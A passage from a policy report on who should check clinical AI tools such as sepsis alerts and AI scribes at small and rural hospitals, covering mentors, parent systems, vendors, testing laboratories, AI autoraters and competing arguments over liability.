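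These networks come closest to a permanent version of the Regional Extension Centers because they already exist and have federal funding. But their grants cover much besides AI, and a webinar for 30 clinics does not test any clinic's scribe. Joint purchasing has a similar limit, since it would not reduce the need for staff and infrastructure, as a participant in CHCF's focus groups pointed out. Clinics that buy together may get a lower price and a better contract, but they would also have to hire a shared analyst to check the tools.

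### The parent hospital and the neighbour

Hospitals that belong to a system report far more checking than independent ones. Duke is an example of a careful parent organisation, because it did not assume that a model it had built was ready for the next hospital it owned. Its alert for adult patients whose condition is getting worse went live at the main hospital in June 2025 and at Duke Raleigh Hospital seven months later. Duke Regional Hospital was still validating the alert when the institute wrote its 2026 report. The team adapts the routine to each site. The main hospital gets about 12 notifications a day and Duke Raleigh about two, though these counts don't show how many were right.

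A parent organisation can take over almost all of the nine tasks, including local validation, because it has analysts and access to records. But it can get them wrong because it is not on site, so staff at the small site have to tell the head office when an alert arrives too late to be useful or goes to a nurse who isn't on duty at night.

An independent hospital can ask whether its nearest large neighbour has tested the same product, but the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* explains why the result may not carry over. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once. A rural hospital usually has fewer patients in all three groups, so a big neighbour's figures may understate how well the model ranks rural patients. But because sepsis is rarer there, the neighbour's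 figures may overstate the share of alerts that would be correct. The neighbour can usefully share its definition of sepsis, its list of known faults and a few hours of its analyst's time, but the small hospital should not copy its cut-off for alerts.

Developers sometimes test their own models at new sites. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested Duke's sepsis model in a community setting that had not supplied its training data (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine learning model*, 2025). Such a setting is the right place to look for a model's weaknesses, but the test was not independent, because Duke's developers took part in it and Duke has licensed the model to a company.

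Neighbours are often competitors, which may make them slow to help. But in the pilot, Duke mentored a community hospital in Raleigh, where it also owns a hospital. This suggests that competition doesn't always prevent help when a third party pays for it.

### The vendor marks its own work

A vendor can test on a scale that no customer could match. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), apparently by the developers of an AI agent that talks to patients, reports a safety evaluation of 306,965 interactions in which clinicians spoke with the agent and flagged anything unsafe. The agent's safety improved over four versions. About as many outputs as there were interactions in that evaluation, with no serious errors, would support the rate Pieces advertised. The paper goes too far when it concludes that testing before launch can ensure safety. A clinician who plays a patient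 may describe symptoms more clearly than a frightened person would, and no test before launch covers the settings a clinic chooses or the updates it later receives.

Vendors can also give customers tools for testing. In the pilot, Epic taught sites to use seismometer, its free tool for evaluating models on a hospital's own records, and it has published the code so outsiders can check the arithmetic. The hospital doesn't have to write its own software, but somebody must still decide which patients count as having had sepsis and when it began. Epic's own choices on those two points made the first version of its sepsis model look better than it was. A small hospital should ask a mentor or parent organisation to settle the definition before it runs any vendor's tool, and it should treat a good score based on 20 cases as cautiously as any other result from so few.

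Of the checking tasks, vendors are best placed to take over monitoring during use, because they can see how the system performs for all their customers. But the hospital needs a way to notice if the vendor doesn't report a problem. It could count the alerts each month, and how many the nurses dismissed, and compare these counts with the vendor's report. If they differ, it can ask the vendor why.

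The conflict of interest can extend beyond the product to surveys of its users. Healthcare Innovation's *NACHC, eClinicalWorks Partner to Advance AI at Community Health Centers* describes an agreement under which eClinicalWorks supports an annual survey of health centres about their IT and AI. The answers will shape the training that the centres' national association offers. The company, which paid the largest of the EHR certification settlements, serves 850 of the 1,512 centres, so many respondents will be describing their difficulties with software from a company that helps fund the survey. Its support need not distort the survey, and the association may have had no other funder.

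The Health AI Partnership has tried to make vendors' statements easier to compare. Four volunteers from three health care organisations helped write a disclosure form that covers a system's purpose, performance, use of data, technical requirements and maintenance, with minimum requirements and instructions for each. A two-doctor practice could send the form to three scribe companies in an afternoon. Because the vendors fill it in, the form organises their claims but does not test them.

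### Laboratories that have yet to arrive

An independent laboratory would avoid the vendor's conflict of interest and the small hospital's shortage of cases. If it pooled a year's records from 100 hospitals that each saw 20 sepsis cases, it would have 2,000. A measured sensitivity of 80% would then be accurate to within about two percentage points.

The Coalition for Health AI has long wanted something like this, and its plan is now a network of "assurance resource providers", outside organisations that test AI models. Fierce Healthcare reported that when the coalition teamed up with the health centres' association, it wanted to expand this network to validate products for safety-net clinics, which treat many low-income patients. It also promised a certification programme for vendors that want to sell to these clinics.

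Since then, progress has been clearer in written plans than in what hospitals have received. In October 2025, *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, by Angus, Khera and colleagues, still described monitoring and certification initiatives as "proposed". Four months later, *HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026), a letter to ONC from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), described several bodies that had written or were still writing schemes for accrediting AI. The academy asked the government for a national registry that would publish how well each clinical AI product performs. The coalition and the Joint Commission have provided hospitals with only their joint guidance of 2025, a set of playbooks, and the Joint Commission's certificate. All of these concern how a hospital manages AI, so they leave the checking to the hospital. Angus and colleagues find that most standards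 for responsible AI likewise deal with monitoring for safety or following a process, and few address whether patients do better.

Accreditation can still help a small hospital. An inspector who asks to see the list of settings gives the IT manager a reason to keep one, just as bank examiners give small banks a reason to keep a list of their models. But the hospitals that apply for a certificate are likely to be those that already have a committee.

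Laboratories would also have to work quickly. The family physicians' letter puts the AI innovation cycle at six or seven months and the research cycle at 18 to 36. A laboratory working at the pace of research would publish its evaluation after the vendor had replaced the product two to six times. Scripted consultations with planted errors would be much faster, and a laboratory could run them on every new version of a scribe, provided it kept the scripts secret. For a sepsis model, it could keep a fixed set of past records from many hospitals and rerun them after each update. Neither method would cover staff training, incident reports or how a particular ward responds to an alert.

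### AI that grades AI

The cheapest way to check an AI system may be to use another one. An AI system that scores another's output is usually called an *autorater*. It might, for instance, compare a scribe's note with the recording and list what is missing or invented. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) combines autoraters with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and expert review. Duke's disclosure label for generative AI also allows expert review, automated scoring or both.

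People still do much of the checking at places that could automate it. Duke has an AI system that writes summaries of intensive care patients for the next shift. Two doctors checked the facts in 8,924 of its outputs by hand, and 98.4% passed. No small clinic could spare two doctors for that, so even an imperfect automated checker would be valuable.

Suppose a clinic's scribe makes serious errors in 5.3% of notes, as the doctors at Davis found, and an autorater catches 80% of those notes but wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among 1,000 notes, 53 have a serious error. The autorater flags 42 of them, along with 95 sound notes. A doctor who rereads the 137 flagged notes finds a serious error in almost a third, which is a far better use of time than rereading all 1,000. The autorater misses the other 11, which then appear to have passed a second check, so the doctor's ordinary review has to continue.

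The 80% figure is invented, and a clinic would need the real one. To measure it to within ten percentage points, doctors would have to find about 60 notes with serious errors, which at the Davis rate means reading more than 1,100. A hub could measure it faster by adding one error to each of 60 correct notes and counting how many the autorater finds. It could then share the result with every clinic that uses the same pair of products, and repeat the test when either product changes.

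An autorater can only check a note against the material it receives. If it has only the note, it cannot detect that the scribe left out an allergy the patient mentioned. If it has a transcript, it will miss transcription errors, and if it uses the same underlying model as the scribe, it may make the same mistakes. Even a perfect comparison with the recording would have passed the note in which both scribes wrote "six hours" after the interpreter had told the patient four. The clinic should therefore prefer an autorater from a different company, and its contract with the scribe's vendor must allow access to the recordings.

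Much of the monitoring of a sepsis alert needs no AI. The invented hospital expects nine or ten flagged patients a month and would see 19 or more by chance in fewer than one month in 200, so a spreadsheet could warn it that something had doubled the alerts. A drop is harder to detect. Five or fewer would occur by chance in about one month in eleven, so the hospital would need about three months of low counts to be fairly sure that alerts had halved. A vendor monitoring 100 such hospitals would notice within days if an update had caused the drop in all of them. But if one hospital's laboratory had renamed a test and the model could no longer read it, only that hospital's own count would show the drop.

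### Who can change the settings

Configuration is the hardest task to hand over, because the results depend on it so heavily and few of the helpers can reach it.

| Helper | What it can do about a hospital's settings |
| --- | --- |
| Mentor | Advise on them, usually without access to the system |
| Shared IT provider or parent | Choose, test and change them for many sites |
| Vendor | Supply sensible defaults, and warn before an update resets them |
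| Laboratory | Test the product at settings that the laboratory chooses |
| Autorater | Show that outputs have changed, but not which setting changed them |

A hospital with a parent organisation or a shared IT provider can hand over the technical side of the checking. An independent hospital can ask a mentor for advice on a cut-off, and can start from the 25 that Epic suggests and Tufts tested. Somebody on the ward must then say whether the nurses can answer the resulting alerts. When one nurse covers the whole floor at night, that nurse would know how many alerts are manageable, and the number may be lower than any outside expert would choose.

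## Arguments over who should carry the duty

The night nurse knows how many alerts she can answer, but she did not choose the sepsis model, and nobody at her hospital can measure how often it is wrong. People who agree on those facts still disagree about who should be responsible for the result. In December 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) asked the public how it could speed up the use of AI in patient care, and several replies addressed this disagreement.

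Some people hold the deployer responsible because it chose the product. Others hold the vendor responsible because it can prevent many faults at a much lower cost. Gulamali and colleagues want public funding for help before regulators require testing. The American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' body, tells practices to avoid AI whose risks they cannot control. The groups that wrote to HHS want vendors to carry more of the duty, as might be expected, since most of them represent hospitals and doctors.

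### The deployer chose the product

An organisation decides whether to use a system, how much authority to give it, what records to keep and which risks to accept. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that liability can make organisations take more care over those decisions. How much care they owe depends on what the system can do. A system that only reads data needs light controls, while one that can make changes needs safeguards in advance and records for later review. On that reasoning, a clinic owes more care over an AI scribe that can place orders than over one that only drafts notes.

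Courts could reach a similar result by treating the AI as the deployer's employee. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) explains that an employer answers for an employee's entire share of fault. If a jury put 60% of the blame for a missed allergy on a clinic's AI scribe, 10% on the clinic's doctor and 30% on a pharmacy, the clinic would answer for 70%.

Hospitals with the same drug database got very different scores, which supports this position because a vendor cannot train the night staff or decide who responds to alerts. Angus and colleagues add that a tool's effects depend heavily on its user interface, users' training and the setting. Gulamali and colleagues make the same point by citing two randomised trials of sepsis alerts, only one of which found a benefit.

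The comparison with an employee fails, however, because a buyer has less control over an AI product. An employer can interview a nurse, watch her work and dismiss her, and can expect the same nurse next month, but the vendor of an AI scribe can replace the model overnight and keep the product's name. Liability encourages buyers to take care only if they can find out what to be careful about. At a January roundtable held by the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, small clinicians asked who is liable when a manufacturer changes an algorithm without telling them (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2026). Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption* quotes a letter in which the American Hospital Association says developers may treat parts of an algorithm as proprietary, so hospitals struggle to find flaws or drift.

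Medical bodies disagree about how much liability physicians should carry. According to Law360, the AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld objected to principles from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors. He said they would make the physician solely liable for harm from these tools, whereas the AMA wants shared liability. The Federation might describe its principles differently. The Federation of American Hospitals (2026) proposes making providers responsible for the care they give and developers responsible for harm caused by the tool or a flaw in its development. This works when the scribe invents a drug, but it settles much less in a case like the lost orders at Spokane, where the product and its configuration were both at fault.

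### The vendor can prevent the harm for less

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave this argument its usual name, the "cheapest cost avoider". Under it, the cost of an accident falls on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party will then pay for prevention when it costs less than the accidents, and otherwise accept the accidents.

Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, turned the idea into a question for courts. Under an older test, named after the American judge Learned Hand, the court itself works out whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. Hirschoff and Calabresi would have the court ask only which party was better placed to make that comparison and act on it. This suits AI, because a judge would find it hard to estimate the cost of properly testing a sepsis model but easy to see who could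 have tested it.

Checking the scribe would cost far less if the vendor did it instead of each clinic. At three minutes a note and $100 an hour for the doctor's time, a clinic would spend $4,300 to check the 860 notes needed to spot a doubling of serious errors. If 1,000 clinics each did this, they would spend $4.3 million on every update. The vendor could check ten times as many notes as any one clinic for $43,000, or 1% of that total, and all 1,000 clinics would benefit.

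The deployer can take other precautions at lower cost than the vendor. A hospital can ask its night nurse how many alerts she can answer, while the vendor would have to ask every night nurse at every customer. A doctor who was in the room can spot an invented symptom in seconds, while the vendor would need the recording and a clinician to listen to it. The test therefore assigns particular precautions and does not imply that the vendor should pay for every accident.

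When it is unclear who could have prevented a harm most cheaply, Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, suggest putting the cost on the party that can most easily correct a mistaken allocation by bargaining. For AI that is usually the vendor, which can change its standard terms for every customer at once. A two-doctor practice would have to persuade the vendor to negotiate, and might not get a reply.

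Later work on AI mostly supports this view. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic analyses tend to find developers the cheapest avoiders, and that the operator's role shrinks as the system becomes more autonomous or the developer's knowledge advantage grows. That work concerns disasters, and a sepsis alert has little autonomy because a nurse decides how to respond, but a vendor knows far more about the system than a 25-bed hospital does. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes considering each party's ability to prevent harm and its resources to compensate for it. When the vendor is a start-up with little money, considering resources can shift the duty back to the hospital, which carries malpractice insurance.

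Another argument for making vendors liable is that they can spread the cost of injuries. In a 1944 case about an exploding bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court reasoned that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and divide the cost among its customers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* extends his argument to most companies that train and deploy AI. If a vendor with 10,000 subscribing doctors had to pay $600,000 for a missed allergy, it could recover the money by charging each doctor $60. A practice that had to pay the same sum alone might close. But if vendors paid for everything, careful clinics would subsidise careless ones, and clinics would have less reason to read the AI's drafts.

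### Buyers who cannot judge quality

Customers' demand for safe products may not be enough to make vendors test thoroughly without a legal duty. The economist George Akerlof (1970) explained why in *The Market for "Lemons"*, using the example of used cars, where sellers know whether a car is bad and buyers do not.

In Akerlof's model of the used-car market, cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2. A car of quality 1 is worth 1 to its owner and 1.5 to a buyer, so both could gain from a sale. If the price is 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. If the price falls to 0.8, owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, the average quality drops to 0.4, and buyers will pay only 0.6. The same happens at every price, so no cars are sold.

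AI vendors face a similar temptation. One that spends $1 million testing its scribe in rural clinics must charge more than a rival that spends nothing, and a two-doctor practice cannot tell the difference. Akerlof adds that the credit for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group, so each seller has less reason to supply it. He also counts the honest trade that dishonesty drives out as one of its costs. If a company advertises one severe error in 100,000 on thin evidence, a rival that measures its errors and publishes a worse figure finds it harder to compete.

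The model does not fit AI in one respect, because the AI market is growing fast. Buyers can see how much time an AI scribe saves, so the danger is limited to what they cannot see, such as rare errors or poor results among older patients. Even published evidence may have little effect on buyers, since many organisations kept Epic's first sepsis model for years after a better one came out.

Akerlof thought that governments could sometimes improve markets in which buyers cannot judge quality, and that private institutions might arise to vouch for it, though these could become powerful enough to cause harm. Small buyers want similar help, and participants in the SBA Office of Advocacy's roundtable asked for certification programmes and shared datasets for testing diagnostic tools. The office argues that clear federal standards would let small health systems rely on certification instead of validating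 every tool themselves.

The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) warned HHS that lighter rules for developers leave purchasers to judge the products, which is hardest for practices with few resources. On 28 December these practices will also lose the protection of the disclosure duty. The academy says developers should have the main responsibility for security against hackers, because they control the code and the servers. This is essentially Calabresi's argument, and it is hard to rebut in the case of security.

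### Help before testing duties

Gulamali and colleagues worry instead that rules could shut poorer sites out of AI. They call the present approach crude because it treats all health organisations as equally able to comply. If regulators required local validation tomorrow, they argue, a rich hospital would assign it to its analysts, while a poor one could not do it and so could not use the AI. They want governments to fund mentoring and technical help before imposing complex duties. This help need not be hugely expensive. If ten small hospitals shared an analyst who cost $150,000 a year, each would pay $15,000.

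The prediction that a mandate would shut small sites out is untested, because no American law has forced small hospitals to validate AI. England's experience suggests a different outcome, since organisations there kept using products without the assurance that its mandatory safety standards require. A small American hospital under a similar rule might keep its sepsis alert without completing the required paperwork. It would then avoid the digital divide that Gulamali and colleagues fear, but its patients would be no safer, while hospitals that obeyed the rule would lose the tool.

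The timetable is another weakness. Hospitals already use these products, so a rule that takes effect only after "significant investment" leaves patients without protection until a government provides the money. The electronic health record programme, by contrast, sent advisers to small practices while the payments for meaningful use were running. Some signatories also work for organisations that could sell or provide the help, including law firms, OCHIN and Epic. Their conflict of interest does not make the argument wrong, and they have more experience of small sites than most regulators.

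The National Rural Health Association (NRHA, 2026) told HHS that rural facilities often lack the expertise to evaluate vendors' claims and the leverage to negotiate indemnities or audit how vendors train their models. The association has more than 21,000 members, including critical access hospitals. It asks for mandatory validation on rural patients before any large rollout, and for public datasets that include them. Small hospitals would not have to meet this testing duty alone. The testing also looks feasible, since ten hospitals like the two critical access hospitals at Mass General Brigham would give a vendor about 500 sepsis cases in under six months, by the broadest definition of sepsis.

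The association and the SBA Office of Advocacy both favour "safe harbours", which would protect providers from liability if they used AI that met recognised standards. The office argues that a duty to validate or override every output undoes the savings that made the tool worth buying. But EHR certification covered the product and not the customer's settings, so a safe harbour on the same terms would protect a hospital that had switched off its most important warnings. It would be safer to protect only hospitals that use certified AI and also take a few steps themselves, such as checking their settings after every update.

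### Leaving the product alone

*Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), a resolution from the AMA's private practice section, reproduces the AMA's policies in full. Under one, practices and institutions should not use AI that brings risks "beyond their capabilities to mitigate". Under another, physicians should think carefully before using a product whose developer will not disclose how it performed, including at similar sites.

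The AMA's policy concerns mitigating risk, which is easier than testing, so the version people sometimes give, "if you can't test it, don't use it", is inaccurate. A doctor can reduce the risk from an AI scribe by reading every draft, without knowing its error rate. Nurses can reduce the risk from a sepsis alert that misses cases by continuing to screen patients by hand. The AMA also says that users must be free to refuse AI. It opposes any policy that makes AI a condition of payment or a licence, and would put all the liability on whoever imposes a mandate that prevents users from reducing the risk. Under that rule, a head office that forced an alert on its rural hospital and forbade changes to the cut-off would carry all the liability.

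When a small practice refuses an AI tool, its patients can lose appointments. One participant in the roundtable reported that AI note-taking saved their hospital 20 minutes of paperwork for each new patient and ten for each returning one. At that rate, a doctor who saw two new and 16 returning patients a day would save 200 minutes, which few doctors would believe, and Gulamali and colleagues describe the evidence on scribes' benefits as mixed. But even a tenth of that saving would free 20 minutes a day, enough for one more appointment. In a town with two doctors, that adds up to several hundred visits a year that patients would otherwise go without or drive an hour for.

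The sepsis alert offers less benefit. In the University of Michigan's test, the first version of Epic's model caught about 7% of all sepsis cases before doctors had treated them. In a hospital with 20 cases a year, that is one or two patients. The second version catches nearly twice the share of cases, so it might find two or three. Any of these patients could die without prompt antibiotics, so losing the alert would matter, but the hospital could recover much of the benefit by putting the same effort into hand screening or faster blood tests.

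A ban may also fail to keep AI out, because clinicians can turn to free tools on their own, as some did at North Country HealthCare. Angus and colleagues note that hospitals may see little cost in turning on a tool inside the health record, although training, maintenance and monitoring can be expensive. A hospital can therefore start using an alert without anyone considering whether to refuse it.

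The rural association's members fear "being left behind" in another wave of innovation. That is a reason to make checked products available to them, but a poor reason to use unchecked ones. The patients who would lose the benefits of AI if members refused it would also suffer most from a model that nobody had tested on patients like them.

### Does inability cancel the duty?

Philosophers often say that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Under this principle, usually credited to Immanuel Kant, the 25-bed hospital has no duty to estimate its alert's sensitivity to within five percentage points this year, because collecting the cases would take 16 years.

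The principle is a weaker defence for the hospital than it seems. A hospital that uses the product on patients must make sure that somebody competent has checked it, and it can always meet that duty by not using the product. In medicine, inability already changes the duty from doing the work to finding someone who can. A family doctor who cannot remove an appendix has no duty to operate, but must send the patient to a surgeon, and would be at fault for attempting the operation even if no surgeon was nearby.

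A duty to find outside help assumes that help is available. A hospital can apply to a mentoring network that has only five places, write to a vendor that never replies, and run out of options. It would be unfair to blame the hospital for the missing test when it has done what it can. The test still needs doing, so the duty passes to those who can do it, namely the vendor and a government that wants rural hospitals to use AI. The hospital still has to choose between refusing the product and using it with safeguards it can manage.

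Courts can also make people pay for harm without blaming them. In 1971 an English court held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, although she could not have met it, because her injured passenger needed compensation and she had insurance. A court could likewise make an insured clinic pay for an AI error that it could not have caught. This argument is weaker where the vendor could pay instead.

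The AMA would go further and spare physicians liability for an AI product's performance when they neither know nor have reason to know of concerns about it. This is a fair point, since a doctor cannot act on a fault that the vendor has hidden. But the rule could reward ignorance, because a practice that never compares an AI scribe's drafts with what patients said will rarely have reason to know of any problems. "Reason to know" should include whatever the practice would have learned from checks that need no expertise.

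### Sorting the duties

The table sorts duties by what they require, to show what those checks are. In it, a seeded case is an invented patient or scripted conversation for which staff already know the right answer.

| Duty | Who can meet it | What it means for the 25-bed hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| List every AI product and feature | Hospital | A spreadsheet, with a new line whenever a contract or release note mentions AI |
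| Name a responsible person | Hospital | A senior nurse for the alert, a doctor for the scribe |
| Ask for evidence from similar sites | Hospital | An email to the vendor, calls to other small hospitals |
| Record settings and check them after updates | Hospital | About an hour each time |
| Run a few seeded cases | Hospital | One invented sepsis patient, five scripted consultations |
| Report faults | Hospital | A screenshot or saved draft with each report |
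| Be able to switch off | Hospital | Hand screening and ordinary note-writing continue |
| Judge the vendor's figures and suggest a cut-off | Hospital with shared help | A mentor or parent advises, and the ward decides |
| Measure accuracy, overall and by patient group | Hospital with shared help | Its cases go into a pool with other hospitals' |
| Write and renew the seeded cases | Hospital with shared help | A network sends new scripts to all its members |
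| Test each version before release | Vendor | Staff read the summary |
| Announce changes, known faults and limits | Vendor | Staff pass the news to the ward |
| Trace a reported fault to other customers and fix it | Vendor | One report starts the search |
| Secure the system against attack | Vendor | Staff look after their own passwords and devices |

A buyer needs no statistical skill to ask a vendor for evidence, and even a poor answer can be a useful warning. Glover, Pachamanova and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding "shiny objects" and heeding "red flags"*, compared two purchases at an academic medical centre with about 1,200 beds. Before buying a scribe, the centre asked similar health systems about it and raised its concerns with the vendor, which answered them. The centre then put the scribe into use successfully. Before buying a messaging system, it asked about staff turnover at the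 vendor and got no real reassurance. It bought the system anyway and abandoned it two years later because the vendor could not deliver the functions it had promised. Glover and colleagues advise buyers to record a vendor's failure to answer as an early warning. Two purchases at one hospital are weak evidence, but a small hospital can follow this advice as easily as a large one.

Duties that need no skill still take time. Suppose the hospital spends eight hours a year on its list, an hour on each of its two AI products after each of six updates, three hours a quarter on seeded cases, and ten minutes on each of the 114 patients the alert flagged. The total is about 51 hours, just over one working week. But hospitals that use AI report about nine uses on average, and at the same rate nine products would take 200 hours. A single IT manager cannot spare five weeks, so the hospital should spend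 most of the time on products that affect treatment. For a tool that predicts missed appointments, an entry on the list and a named person would be enough.

The scribe passes this test easily. The hospital's doctors can check the drafts, the hospital can replace the product within weeks, and the main duties it cannot meet, such as testing new versions, belong to the vendor. The hospital could start with one or two volunteers if the vendor agrees to give notice of changes and let it keep the original drafts.

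The hospital should first ask the sepsis alert's vendor for results from critical access hospitals and the definition of sepsis used to get them. If the vendor has none and no mentor or neighbour can help, the hospital should leave the alert off and concentrate on hand screening. If results from similar hospitals are good, the senior nurse could run the alert alongside hand screening. She could switch it off herself if the monthly count of flagged patients changed sharply, and the ward would still be screening patients by hand.
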